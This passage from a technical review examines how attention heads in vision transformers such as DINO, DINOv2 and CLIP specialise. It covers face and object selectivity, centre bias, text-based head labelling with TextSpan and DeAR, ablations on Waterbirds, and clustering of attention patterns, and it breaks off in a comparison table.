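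However, the same heads responded to images with no faces. The researchers tested them on artificial patterns in which one item differed from the rest in colour, size, shape or orientation, and G1 heads attended to the odd item each time. These heads also attended to a square that differed from its background only in the direction of its hatching, which a classical model of visual salience missed. G2 heads behaved similarly, so responding to what stands out isn't unique to the heads that select faces.

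In one film clip, two boys talk to each other, and adults who watched it switched their gaze between them four times. G1 heads attended mainly to the boy on the right, whose face was larger and turned towards the camera, so they did not select both faces equally. The models received each frame separately and had no information about movement, which may be why the heads did not follow the turns in the conversation.

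A G1 head plausibly gives each region a learned score and attends to the region with the highest. Faces would score highly, but an unusual shape could score highest when no face is present. This would account for both sets of results. Researchers could test this by putting a face and an odd-coloured object in the same image and varying how noticeable each is. If the head still attended to a small, dull face beside a bright object, that would be good evidence that it responds to faces themselves and not just to whatever stands out.

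Yamamoto and colleagues suggested that DINO learns to detect faces because they appear in about half of its training images. In a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, 98 had a recognisable human face and 388 had an animal with a recognisable head and face. A yes-or-no feature carries the most information, one bit, when it is present half the time. This argument is weak on its own, because any other feature present in half the images would carry just as much. Training DINO on sets with different proportions of faces would test the suggestion directly.

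It is also unclear whether any head consistently selects another named part, such as a wheel or a leg, across images. One could test this with the part outlines in PartImageNet by dividing the share of a head's attention that a part receives by the share of the image it covers. A face that covers 5% of the image and receives 40% of the attention has a ratio of 8, while a torso that covers 15% and receives 30% has a ratio of 2. A part-selective head would have a high ratio for the same part in most images, including those where that part is small or near the edge.

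Walmer and colleagues used PartImageNet to measure how much attention overlaps with the salient object, which doesn't show whether a head selects particular parts. Pan and colleagues found paired directions that show models can represent parts, but each pair is only one component of a head. Researchers can also label CLIP's heads with words, but these labels don't identify image regions.

### Do the heads just follow the centre?

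Photographers usually put their subject near the middle, so a head that always attends to the centre could appear to select objects. Suppose a square object is half as wide as the image, and a fixed square mask in the centre is 0.6 times as wide as the image. If the object is in the centre, the IoU is 0.25/0.36, or 0.69. If the object moves sideways to touch the edge of the image, the IoU falls to 0.15/0.46, or 0.33. Even then, the fixed mask scores higher than the untrained network did in the DINO experiment.

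A fixed central mask would therefore be a useful baseline, but neither Caron and colleagues nor Walmer and colleagues report one. The label-trained model is a poor substitute because its late heads often attend to a few arbitrary patches. It could score lower than DINO even if DINO's heads did little more than attend to the centre.

There is some evidence that attention is biased towards the centre of the image. Averaged over thousands of images, the CLS attention maps from the late layers of DINO and MoCo are blobs in the middle, which Walmer and colleagues attributed to the way people take photographs. Nozawa and colleagues found the same bias in DINOv2. In one photograph of doughnuts in front of a box, every head in DINOv2's last layer attended at least partly to the box, and they suggested this was because part of it was in the centre.

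But a fixed preference for the centre can't explain several other results. It would not produce sharp outlines around differently shaped animals, as G2 heads do. In the clip with two boys, G1 heads attended mainly to the boy on the right, although the boy on the left was closer to the centre of the screen. The similar results on COCO are also weak evidence against it, since everyday scenes often have several objects away from the middle.

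On balance, these heads respond to what is in the image, but central objects probably inflate their scores by an unknown amount. Researchers could measure that amount by cropping each photograph several times to place the same object in the centre and near each edge, then comparing the masks.

### Training heads to cover different regions

Standard self-supervised training compares the whole model's output with a target, which does not directly reward heads for covering different regions. Nozawa and colleagues argued that DINOv2's heads are therefore often ambiguous or too similar, and changed the training to make them specialise.

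Their method builds on DINOv2's teacher and student networks. For each training image, it chooses a random box and adds two tasks:

1. The first task keeps the five last-layer heads that attend most to the box and silences the other 11. The student sees the whole image, but its output has to match the teacher's output for the box alone.
2. The second task keeps the five heads that attend most to the area outside the box. The student's output has to match the teacher's output for an image in which the box is hidden.

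The boxes are random, so nobody has to mark objects. The researchers trained a ViT-L (16 heads per layer, four register tokens) from scratch on ImageNet, with and without these tasks.

In the standard DINOv2 model, most heads' average attention maps concentrated on the centre. In the model trained with the first task, different heads favoured different places, and in the one trained with the second, some heads avoided the centre. The model trained on both tasks had both kinds of head. In the photograph of doughnuts, four of its heads each attended mainly to one doughnut.

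Average maps can't prove that the original heads were alike, because a head that selects faces and one that selects bodies would both produce a central blob after averaging over enough photographs. Nozawa and colleagues acknowledged that standard DINOv2 heads specialise by content, capturing different features of the same image.

Their entropy measurements are better evidence. They computed each head's entropy and averaged it over the heads, then averaged the heads' maps and computed the entropy of the result. If all the heads had the same map, the two numbers would be equal. The more the maps differ, the more averaging spreads out the attention, so the gap between the two numbers measures how different the heads are. A value of 1 means uniform attention:

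| Training | Average entropy of the heads | Entropy of the averaged map | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.884 | 0.927 | 0.042 |
| DINOv2 with both tasks | 0.749 | 0.917 | 0.167 |

On a grid of 196 patches, these gaps are about 0.3 and 1.3 bits. Sixteen heads that never attended to the same patch would have a gap of 4 bits, so the standard heads overlapped heavily. The extra tasks made the heads about four times as distinct by this measure, but they still overlapped a good deal.

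This agrees with Yamamoto and colleagues' finding that almost two thirds of the heads in the chosen layers of the original DINO belonged to the cluster of heads that attend to whole figures. However, heads with similar attention maps aren't necessarily redundant, because two heads can attend to the same animal and pass on different information about it.

Making the heads more distinct also improved the masks, but only when the researchers combined the two tasks. Together, the tasks raised mean IoU on ImageNet-Segmentation from 63.7% to 67.3%, while either one alone left it almost unchanged. The first task made the masks more accurate near the edges of the image and less accurate in the centre. The second improved them in a ring around the centre. The combination kept most of both gains and lost much less accuracy in the centre.

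The new specialisation depends partly on position. A head that favours the lower left of most images may select a doughnut there but not the same doughnut in the upper right. The method also doesn't let researchers choose which head covers which region, so they find out only after training.

The extra tasks also lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet from 82.6% to 81.8% and increased training time from just under three days to almost five and a half. Nozawa and colleagues suggested that ordinary ImageNet classification gains little from attention to many regions, because most images have one main object near the centre. When they applied the head selection two layers earlier, leaving two ordinary attention layers to combine the results, accuracy recovered to 82.2% and the masks were at least as good.

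## Labelling heads by what they add to the image representation

Classifying heads by distance, position or region puts two heads with the same attention map in the same group, even if one passes on a dog's colour and the other its breed. To tell them apart, researchers examine the vector each head adds to the model's image representation.

### The representation as a sum

CLIP's image representation is the final CLS token multiplied by a matrix P, which maps it into the space that images share with text. The CLS token is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term. Gandelsman and colleagues could therefore write the representation of an image I as

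M(I) = Pz₀ + Σₗ Σₕ cₗₕ + Σₗ Pmₗ

Here z₀ is the CLS token's starting vector, mₗ is what the MLP in layer l adds to the CLS token, and cₗₕ is the contribution of head h in layer l. Each head's contribution is itself a sum over tokens:

cₗₕ = Σᵢ aᵢ P W_O W_V zᵢ

where zᵢ is token i as it enters the layer and aᵢ is the attention that the CLS token gives it. Two heads with the same weights aᵢ can still contribute different vectors if their value and output matrices differ.

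In ViT-L/14, which has 384 heads and 24 MLPs, the first sum has 409 terms. Splitting each head's contribution over 257 tokens gives 98,688 pieces. *TraceCLIP* (2026) sums these pieces over the heads to get one vector per patch, which it compares directly with text.

The formula leaves out a normalisation step, in which the model subtracts the final token's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Gandelsman and colleagues recorded both numbers while the model processed each image and then treated them as constants. This keeps the sum exact for that image, although deleting a head from the model would change both numbers.

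### Which layers contribute directly

The researchers used three OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images. They tested them on zero-shot classification, in which the model compares an image's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and chooses the closest.

When the researchers replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages, ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. The other two models lost 1.7 and 3.2 percentage points. They then did the same to the attention layers, starting with the first. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, where it dropped sharply.

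Almost everything that reaches the output directly comes from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total in ViT-L/14. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled these heads. The early layers and MLPs still matter, because they build the tokens that the late heads use.

### How TextSpan chooses descriptions

Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with one head's contributions to many images and a long list of text descriptions. CLIP's text model turns the descriptions into vectors, and the algorithm keeps only the part of each vector that lies in the space of the head's contributions. It then works as follows:

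1. For each description, take the dot product of its vector with the head's contribution to each image, and compute the variance of the results.
2. Choose the description with the highest variance.
3. Subtract from each contribution the part that lies along the chosen description. Do the same to the other descriptions.
4. Repeat with what is left.

For example, suppose a head contributes (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) to four images, and the list has three descriptions:

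| Description | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector after round 1 | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A circle | (1, 0) | 9 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| A ball | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| A red object | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The first choice is "a circle", which accounts for 9 of the 10 units of variance. Subtracting it leaves contributions of (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the second choice is "a red object". Ranking the descriptions by their variance in round 1 would have put "a ball" second, which describes nearly the same property as "a circle".

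The algorithm uses variance to find what distinguishes one image from another. If a head added the same vector to every image, that vector would not affect the head's labels.

Gandelsman and colleagues chose up to 60 descriptions for each head from 3,498 written by ChatGPT. To check that these captured what the heads contribute, they replaced each late head's contribution with the part that lies along its 60 descriptions, and replaced everything else with averages. ViT-L/14 still reached 72.8% accuracy.

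This is less impressive than it sounds, because each head in ViT-L/14 computes only 64 numbers before its output matrix expands them. Its contributions therefore occupy roughly 64 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and almost any 60 independent directions within that space would capture most of them. It is more impressive that ChatGPT's descriptions gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every set size tested, including 10 per head.

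### The labels

The researchers read each head's descriptions and named the property they had in common, if there was one. Layers and heads are numbered from 0 here, so layer 23 is the last:

| Layer, head | Property | Some of the top five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 23, 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| 21, 11 | Geographical location | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
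| 22, 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| 22, 1 | Shape | "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| 22, 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| 20, 5 | None clear | "An image of Samoa", "A photo with the letter K", "Serendipitous discovery" |

Some properties belong to several heads. Four heads in layers 21 and 22 have top descriptions that are mostly colours, and a head in layer 20 has descriptions such as "Image with five subjects", much like those of the counting head in layer 23. The paper lists the same texture descriptions under layer 23, head 12 in its main text and under layer 22, head 0 in its appendix, so one of those labels is probably a misprint.

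Gandelsman and colleagues gave three possible reasons why some heads have no clear label. A head may not correspond to a coherent property, the list may lack the right descriptions, or several heads may have a clear role only when their contributions are added together.

To check the labels, the researchers searched for images to which a head made similar contributions. For one image, the search returned other black-and-white objects when it used the colour head, and other images with two objects when it used the counting head. They also mapped which patches contributed to a description. In one photograph, a location head's contribution along the direction "Photo taken in Paris, France" came from the patches that showed the Eiffel Tower. These examples fit the labels well, but they don't give an error rate.

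### Models trained without text

TextSpan needs image and text vectors in the same space, which DINO and models trained on labels don't have. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extended the approach to DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, and to Swin and MaxViT, which limit some attention to windows or grids of patches.

Their first tool, RepDecompose, works backwards from the final representation through the model's calculation. It splits linear steps into the terms they add together and stops at nonlinear ones. This gives the contribution of each head and MLP without a new derivation for each model design.

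The second tool, CompAlign, learns a matrix fᵢ that maps the contribution cᵢ of each component into CLIP's space. It trains these matrices to minimise

average of [1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢcᵢ, z)] + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

where z is CLIP's vector for the same image, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term makes the mapped contributions add up to a vector that points in the same direction as CLIP's. The second keeps each matrix close to a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

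The second term matters because an unrestricted matrix could change a head's label. Suppose a head's contributions have a spread of 3 along a shape direction and 1 along a texture direction. A matrix that stretched the texture direction fivefold would change these to 3 and 5, and the head's label would change from shape to texture. A rotation leaves both spreads unchanged.

DeiT can be used to check the mapping because its classifier has a vector for each ImageNet class. The researchers used TextSpan to find the ten best class names for each component, first with DeiT's vectors and then with CLIP's after the mapping. On average, 18.5% of the names matched exactly, compared with 15.5% without the rotation term and 8% with a single unrestricted matrix for all components. Choosing ten of the 1,000 classes at random would give 1%. The mapping therefore preserves some information, but it changes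 most of the labels, in some cases to names with similar meanings.

Balasubramanian and colleagues scored every component on every feature, because they concluded that a fixed label for each component was too rigid. They defined a feature by a few examples, such as "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern", and considered only the directions in CLIP's space that those examples span. The score is the correlation, across images, between a component's contribution and the full representation, both restricted to those directions.

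Many components encoded the same feature, especially in models trained on ImageNet. In DeiT, a large share of components could find images of forests and beaches. Single components in Swin and MaxViT did not respond strongly to any feature, but groups of them encoded features well.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they replaced layers' contributions with averages, starting from the last layer. The ImageNet accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 soon fell to zero, while the four ImageNet-trained models reached zero only after losing more than half their layers. These four include DINO, which was trained without labels, and DeiT, which was trained with them, so this redundancy doesn't depend on training with labels. It may depend on the training data, but the models also differ in other ways.

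The mapping to CLIP could itself have created the specialisation, so the researchers used CLIP only to choose the components and then compared images in the model's own space. For a handbag with a leopard print, searching with the components chosen for pattern returned images of leopards, while searching with those chosen for fabric returned other glossy bags. They adjusted the number of components for each image, so this shows that the specialisation can exist without CLIP but not how reliable it is.

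### Attribute, generalisation and mixed heads

*DeAR* keeps discrete categories but bases them on how varied a head's descriptions are. It applies TextSpan to the 48 heads in the last four layers of a CLIP ViT-B/16. It then converts the descriptions into vectors with SBERT, which places sentences with similar meanings close together, and groups them with a clustering algorithm that doesn't need a preset number of groups.

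This produced 12 groups, including location, text, object, animal, photographic style and emotion. The researchers selected five that they considered distinct and useful for recognising images: colour, shape, texture, object and location. They then assigned each of a head's descriptions to the closest group and computed the head's concept entropy. This uses the same formula as the entropy of an attention map, but with the share of descriptions in each group in place of the attention weights. For a head with ten descriptions:

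| Descriptions | Concept entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten colours | 0 bits |
| Nine colours, one texture | 0.47 bits |
| Five colours, five textures | 1 bit |
| Two in each of five groups | 2.32 bits |

A head with low entropy is an attribute head, one with high entropy is a generalisation head, and one in between is a mixed head.

"Generalisation" is too strong a label for high entropy. A head's descriptions could be varied because it combines many useful properties, or because nothing on the list describes it well. The CLIP head whose descriptions included Samoa and the letter K would probably have high entropy, but that alone is no reason to think it helps the model generalise.

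Concept entropy also gives every description equal weight. In the TextSpan example, the head's two labels were "a circle", which explained 90% of the variance, and "a red object", which explained 10%. If these belong to different groups, the head has a concept entropy of 1 bit, the same as a head that varies equally with shape and colour. Weighting the descriptions by the variance they explain would reduce the entropy to 0.47 bits.

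The researchers used the categories to adapt CLIP to new tasks. They added learnable tokens for the five attributes and gave each attribute head access only to the token for its own attribute. Mixed heads could attend to all the new tokens, and generalisation heads to none. The method averaged 82.7% across 11 datasets, against 81.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the classes used for training and on new classes.

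That result supports the method as a whole, which includes other changes to training and prediction. Applying the same access rules to randomly chosen heads would show how much of the gain comes from the categories.

### Relations between heads

A label describes one head at a time, so it can't show whether two heads support or duplicate each other. *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers*, a paper from 2026, describes four relations to cover this:

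- *Expertise*: a head responds strongly to a small region that matters for the task.
- *Collaboration*: heads cover complementary regions, such as a dog's ears and its eyes.
- *Interference*: heads respond to background or context that can mislead the model.
- *Redundancy*: heads cover much the same regions as others and add little.

In the paper's examples of redundancy, removing the redundant heads barely changed a visualisation of the model's attention, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads visibly distorted it. This is evidence that the heads are redundant in where they attend, but a separate test is needed to tell whether they are also redundant in what they contribute.

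The paper also gives a written caption for each of the 48 heads in the last four layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. *DeAR* names five attribute heads in an OpenCLIP model of the same design, so the two sets of labels can be compared. Layers are numbered from 1 and heads from 0:

| Layer, head | Attribute | Caption in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 5 | Texture | Intricate, detailed patterns |
| 12, 0 | Location | Vast, open natural landscapes |
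| 12, 5 | Shape | Animal patterns and textures |
| 12, 7 | Object | Objects with reflective surfaces |
| 12, 10 | Colour | High colour contrast |

Four of the five broadly agree, which would be unlikely if the labels were arbitrary or the two models had unrelated weights. The exception is the shape head, whose descriptions in *DeAR* include "A regular octagon" and "A scalene triangle", but also "Herringbone pattern" and "A polka dot". The head apparently responds to both shapes and patterns, so "shape" is too narrow, and this helps to explain the disagreement.

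The captions are less informative for the model as a whole. Of the 48 captions, 18 mention vivid colours or strong contrast. Many heads may share this property, or it may be a default description for heads with no clearer property.

### Removing heads that carry a misleading cue

If a label is right, removing the heads with that label should reduce the model's use of the property it names. Researchers often test this on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of water birds and land birds with backgrounds of water or land. A model that relies on the background will misclassify a water bird on land. Researchers usually report the model's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

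Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the heads they had labelled as geographical or image location with averages. For comparison, they did the same to ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result:

| Model | Location heads removed | Random heads removed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 72.9% | 57.7% | 47.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.5% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
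| ViT-H/14 | 43.3% | 37.0% | 37.2% |

Removing the location heads improved accuracy in all three models without further training. In ViT-L/14, accuracy rose by 25.2 percentage points, compared with 10 points for the best of five trials that removed random heads. Using the best trial favours the random heads, so the 15-point difference is good evidence for the labels. The evidence from ViT-B/16 is weaker because the difference is about 5 points.

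Random removal can help if some of the removed heads also carry location, as heads from the late layers may, or if some heads are harmful in general. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads in a CLIP ViT-B in turn and found that removing a single harmful head raised mean recall in image–text search by up to 1.2%.

*Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* reports the average of five trials of removing random heads, rather than the best trial. In ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy was 47.0% for the unchanged model, 49.9% with random heads removed, and 60.1% with the interfering heads removed. The 10.2-point gap between the two kinds of removal is much larger than the random trials' standard deviation of 2.5 points. Removing the interfering heads also raised average accuracy from 76.6% to 83.3%, while removing random heads left it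 about the same.

Balasubramanian and colleagues removed the ten components that scored highest for location relative to birds. They used a cleaned version of Waterbirds, without backgrounds that already contained birds:

| Model | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% | 74.4% |
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% |
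| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% |

Average accuracy rose in all six models as well. This consistency is encouraging, especially for the models trained without text. But the main results include no comparison with randomly chosen components, so they don't show how much of each gain depends on choosing the right ones.

That comparison also matters for other cues. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) removed heads that respond to misleading words written in an image, such as the wrong name on an object. One test used the modified CLIP in a larger vision-language model, which answered 3,166 multiple-choice questions at each of three levels of difficulty. On the easy and medium levels, removing random heads from the same layers gave almost exactly the same accuracy as removing the chosen heads. Removing the chosen heads gave better results only on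 the hard level, with 28 more correct answers, or 0.9 percentage points. This difference is uncertain because the test used only one random selection of heads.

### What a label can miss

A label can only come from the list of descriptions. If the list in the TextSpan example had contained only "a red object", the algorithm would have returned it as the head's best label, even though it explains just a tenth of the variance. Reporting the share of variance each description explains would show that the label fits poorly.

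The list can also favour some properties over others. After seeing their first results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the patterns they had found, such as colours and letters. This gave colour and letter heads a better chance of getting five matching descriptions. A head for a property that nobody had thought of would still get a mixed set of descriptions.

Even a consistent list of descriptions may name the wrong property. In photographs, beaches and blue tones often occur together, so a head that responds to blue could get descriptions of beaches. The published lists also show only the first five of up to 60 descriptions. A head whose first five are all places could look specialised even if it also varies along many directions unrelated to places.

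*Pruning the Paradox* (2025) measures how consistent each head's descriptions are by having language models judge whether they fit a single concept. Pruning the heads with the most consistent descriptions damaged performance much more than pruning other heads. Heads with consistent labels therefore tend to be important, but this doesn't show that the labels are correct.

Some of these problems arise because a whole head is a large unit to describe with one word. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) divides a different kind of CLIP model, a convolutional network with a final attention layer, into pairs of one neuron and one head. The contributions of each pair lie almost entirely along a single direction. Keeping 20% of these contributions and averaging the rest lowered accuracy by only about 5%. The pairs are easier to label than whole heads, but there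 are many more of them.

*CIGMA* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) uses altered images to measure how much a model's heads rely on the foreground and the background. This method needs no list of text descriptions, but it tests only one distinction at a time.

None of these changes to the labels solves the problem of indirect effects. In the Waterbirds test on ViT-L/14, for example, layers 21 to 23 can still pass on background information from a location head in layer 20, so the test may underestimate how much the model depends on that head. Replacing the head's output before the later layers use it would capture both its direct effect and its indirect effect through those layers.

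## Testing the categories by clustering and by removing heads

Researchers defined most of the categories so far by first choosing a property, such as attention distance or overlap with an object. In clustering, an algorithm first groups similar heads, and people then interpret the groups. Removing heads then tests whether heads with the same label affect the model in the same way.

### Attention by ring of neighbours

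Li and colleagues (2023) examined four pretrained vision transformers and illustrated their results with one that has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a 14×14 grid of patches. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, half from the ten classes the model predicted best and half from the ten it predicted worst.

The researchers replaced mean attention distance with a profile of 14 numbers, one for each ring of patches around a given patch. Ring 0 is the patch itself, ring 1 is the patches that touch it, including diagonally, and ring 2 is the patches around those. They calculated each patch's average attention to the patches in each ring, then averaged the values for each ring over all patches that have that ring.

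For example, suppose a patch far from the edges gives 40% of its attention to itself (ring 0), 40% to ring 1 and 20% to ring 2. Ring 1 has eight patches and ring 2 has 16, so the profile, which averages over the patches in each ring, begins 0.40, 0.05, 0.0125. Ring 0 looks eight times as strong as ring 1, although both receive the same total. The advantage of averaging is that uniform attention gives a flat profile.

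Li and colleagues summarised each profile by its entropy, which is low when one ring dominates and reaches 3.8 bits when all 14 rings receive equal attention. In early layers, some heads had low entropy and attended to the patch itself or its neighbours, while others attended evenly to every ring. In late layers, all the heads attended evenly.

The profile does not include direction. Away from the edges, a head that attends only to the right-hand neighbour and a head that spreads its attention evenly over all eight neighbours both have an average of 1/8 in ring 1 and zero elsewhere. Telling them apart requires the full table of attention weights.

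### Thirteen patterns

For each image, the attention between patches in one head forms a 196×196 matrix with 38,416 weights. Li and colleagues had 144,000 of these matrices, from 144 heads and 1,000 images. They first tried t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat plot, but it didn't clearly separate the different patterns.

They then set the largest 1% of weights to 1 and the rest to 0, and trained an autoencoder on the results. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. When the researchers applied t-SNE to the compressed versions, clear clusters appeared. They looked through the heads and described 13 patterns, all built from four basic ones:

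| Basic pattern | Where patches attend | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | To themselves or to patches at a fixed displacement | Content-agnostic |
| Horizontal | To several patches in their own row | Content-agnostic |
| Vertical | To the same few patches as one another | Content-relevant |
| Block | To other patches in the same region | Content-relevant |

The names describe lines in the matrix. Its rows and columns list the patches in reading order, so the patch directly above another comes 14 entries earlier. A head that always attends to the patch above therefore produces a line parallel to the main diagonal and 14 cells away from it.

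Four heads in layer 1 (counting from 0) attended to the patch on the right, below, on the left and above, respectively. Four heads in layer 2 did the same, and for each of these layer 2 heads, the matrices from different images formed an isolated cluster. Offset heads had already appeared in aligned maps and in joint plots of queries and keys. Finding them again with a method that didn't test for displacement is good evidence that the category is real.

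The evidence for content-relevant heads as a category is weaker. Their patterns change from image to image, so most of their matrices fell into one large, scattered cluster, mainly from later layers. This cluster could contain several types of head that the method can't separate. People also identified the 13 patterns by inspecting the plot, so others might merge or split some of them.

Reducing the weights to 0 and 1 also loses information. If the 1% cutoff applies to each matrix separately, it marks 384 weights. A head that attends only to the right-hand neighbour has 182 strong weights, because the 14 patches at the right edge have no such neighbour. The other 202 marked weights would be much weaker, but the autoencoder would treat all 384 the same way.

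A vertical pattern can also arise without any dependence on content, for example if a head always attends to the centre of the image or has an attention sink on an arbitrary patch. Checking whether the vertical lines move when the object moves would help to distinguish these heads from ones that respond to content.

In some offset heads, patches at the edge of the image attend to the CLS token in place of the missing neighbour. For example, in a head where each patch attends to the one below, the bottom row attends to the CLS token. A token receives information from the tokens it attends to, so this head moves information up the image and from the CLS token into the bottom row. Li and colleagues interpreted it the opposite way, as passing information down the image to the CLS token for classification. The CLS token may be a default target when the usual neighbour is missing, since each patch's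 attention weights must still sum to 1.

### Four measures of importance

To find out which heads matter, Li and colleagues set each head's attention weights to zero in turn and measured four things:

- *Probability*: the drop in the probability of the correct class.
- *Divergence*: the change in the probabilities of all classes.
- *CLS distance*: the change in direction of the CLS token's attention output in the same layer.
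- *Patch distance*: the average change in direction of the patch tokens' attention outputs in the same layer.

For the second, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the predictions before and after removal, and M is their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

Suppose the model gives 50% to the correct class and 50% to one wrong class. If removing a head moves the second 50% to a different wrong class, the probability measure is 0 but the divergence is 0.5 bits.

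Heads 4 and 9 in layer 0 were very important by both measures of the final prediction. The researchers then set only some of each head's weights to zero, to test attention among patches separately from attention involving the CLS token. For a photograph of a macaw, head 4 mattered only because of attention among patches, and each patch attended to itself. Head 9 mattered because the CLS token attended to itself. Head 5 in the last layer mattered because of attention between the CLS token and the patches, and the CLS token attended to the bird's wings.

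The result for head 9 may be an artefact of the removal method. The CLS token enters layer 0 with the same vector for every image. If the token attends almost entirely to itself in this head, the head adds nearly the same vector to it for every image, and that vector carries almost no information about the image. Setting the vector to zero can still change the prediction, while replacing it with its average would probably have little effect.

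Head 4 also shows that a head's attention pattern doesn't determine its importance. Li and colleagues found other heads with similar matrices, in which patches mostly attended to themselves, but these had much less effect on the prediction. Their self-attention was weaker and varied more between images, so a finer description of the pattern might explain part of the difference.

### Why removing a head may have little effect

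Head 4 in layer 1 makes every patch attend to the one above. Removing it changed the patch tokens in its own layer considerably and consistently across images, but barely changed the final prediction. Li and colleagues explained that head 3 in layer 2, which has the same pattern, may supply the missing information.

This is plausible, but they removed only one head at a time. Removing both heads together would test it. If removing either head alone lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point and removing both lowers it by 10, the heads can probably replace each other. If removing both lowers it by 2 points, their effects add up, and the change in layer 1 may not matter much for classification.

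A large effect from removing two heads together can have more than one cause. The second head might already do the same job in the intact model, or it might change its behaviour when the first head is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found such a change in language models. Removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more, which partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but incomplete compensation when single heads were removed, across model sizes and families.

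Some of this compensation occurred for heads in the last layer, which have no later attention or MLP layers to replace them. The final normalisation is one possible cause. It rescales the token, so removing a large contribution can make the remaining ones larger.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) suggests another explanation for some apparent repair in language models. Later heads may already oppose earlier ones in the intact model. For example, if an early head adds 10 to the score for the correct answer and a later head responds by subtracting 4, removing the early head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The smaller drop looks like repair, but the later head has only stopped opposing the early one.

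Vision transformers also have heads whose effects oppose each other. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) analysed pairs of heads in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. Paths through two heads had a small net effect on classification because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled out. A small net effect therefore doesn't mean that the individual contributions are small. The analysis covers the intact model, so it doesn't show how later heads respond when an earlier one is removed.

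### Clustering heads by their peak attention

In *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026) let an algorithm group the attention heads. They studied DINOv2 models with 72 heads (ViT-S) and 144 heads (ViT-B), using the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

A head's peak weight for an image is the largest attention weight that the CLS token gives to any patch. The similarity between two heads is the correlation between their peak weights across images. Spectral clustering treats the heads as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar heads, and cuts the network into K groups. The method favors cuts through weak links and avoids very small groups.

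This measure compares how strongly heads focus, without considering where. Suppose three heads have these peak weights:

| Head | Attends to | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Face | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | Background | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | Face | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Heads A and B have a correlation of 1, while A and C have a correlation of −0.5. The method would group A with B, even though A and C attend to the same part of every image.

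With two clusters, the heads divided mainly by depth. In ViT-S, most heads in layers 0 to 7 were in one cluster and most heads in the last four layers were in the other. In ViT-B, the division was between layers 8 and 9. Some heads did not fit this pattern, such as head 3 in the last layer of ViT-S, which was more similar to heads in much earlier layers.

With four clusters, ViT-S kept a distinct late group, now limited to the last two or three layers, and the extra groups came mostly from the early cluster. In ViT-B, both original clusters split. With three clusters, ViT-B's third cluster contained some of the heads from the last three layers on the CIFAR-100 photographs, but heads scattered throughout the network on ImageNet.

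### How many types are there?

One way to check a set of clusters is the silhouette score. For a head whose average distance is a from its own cluster and b from the nearest other cluster, it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means that the clusters are well separated, and a score near 0 means that a head is about equally close to two of them. Two of the four-cluster results from Książek and colleagues have average scores of 0.097 and 0.078. A head with such a score is only about 8–10% closer to its own cluster than to the next one. In a separate plot, the heads changed fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The clusters therefore probably divide a continuous range, and more clusters would divide it more finely.

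Different criteria can also give different numbers of clusters for the same heads. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) clustered heads in ESM-C, a transformer trained on protein sequences. The silhouette score was best with two groups, but the elbow method, which finds the point where adding groups stops helping much, gave three. The researchers chose three because this separated heads that attend by relative position from heads that attend to particular amino acids. This was reasonable, but it means the number of types depended partly on which grouping was easiest to interpret.

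The choice of similarity measure matters even more. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) grouped heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, by how much each head contributed on each sample. Some heads contributed consistently across samples, while others contributed only on particular ones. The results from image models use other measures and give other divisions:

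| Study | What it compared | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Positions of the strongest weights between patches | 13 patterns, named by people |
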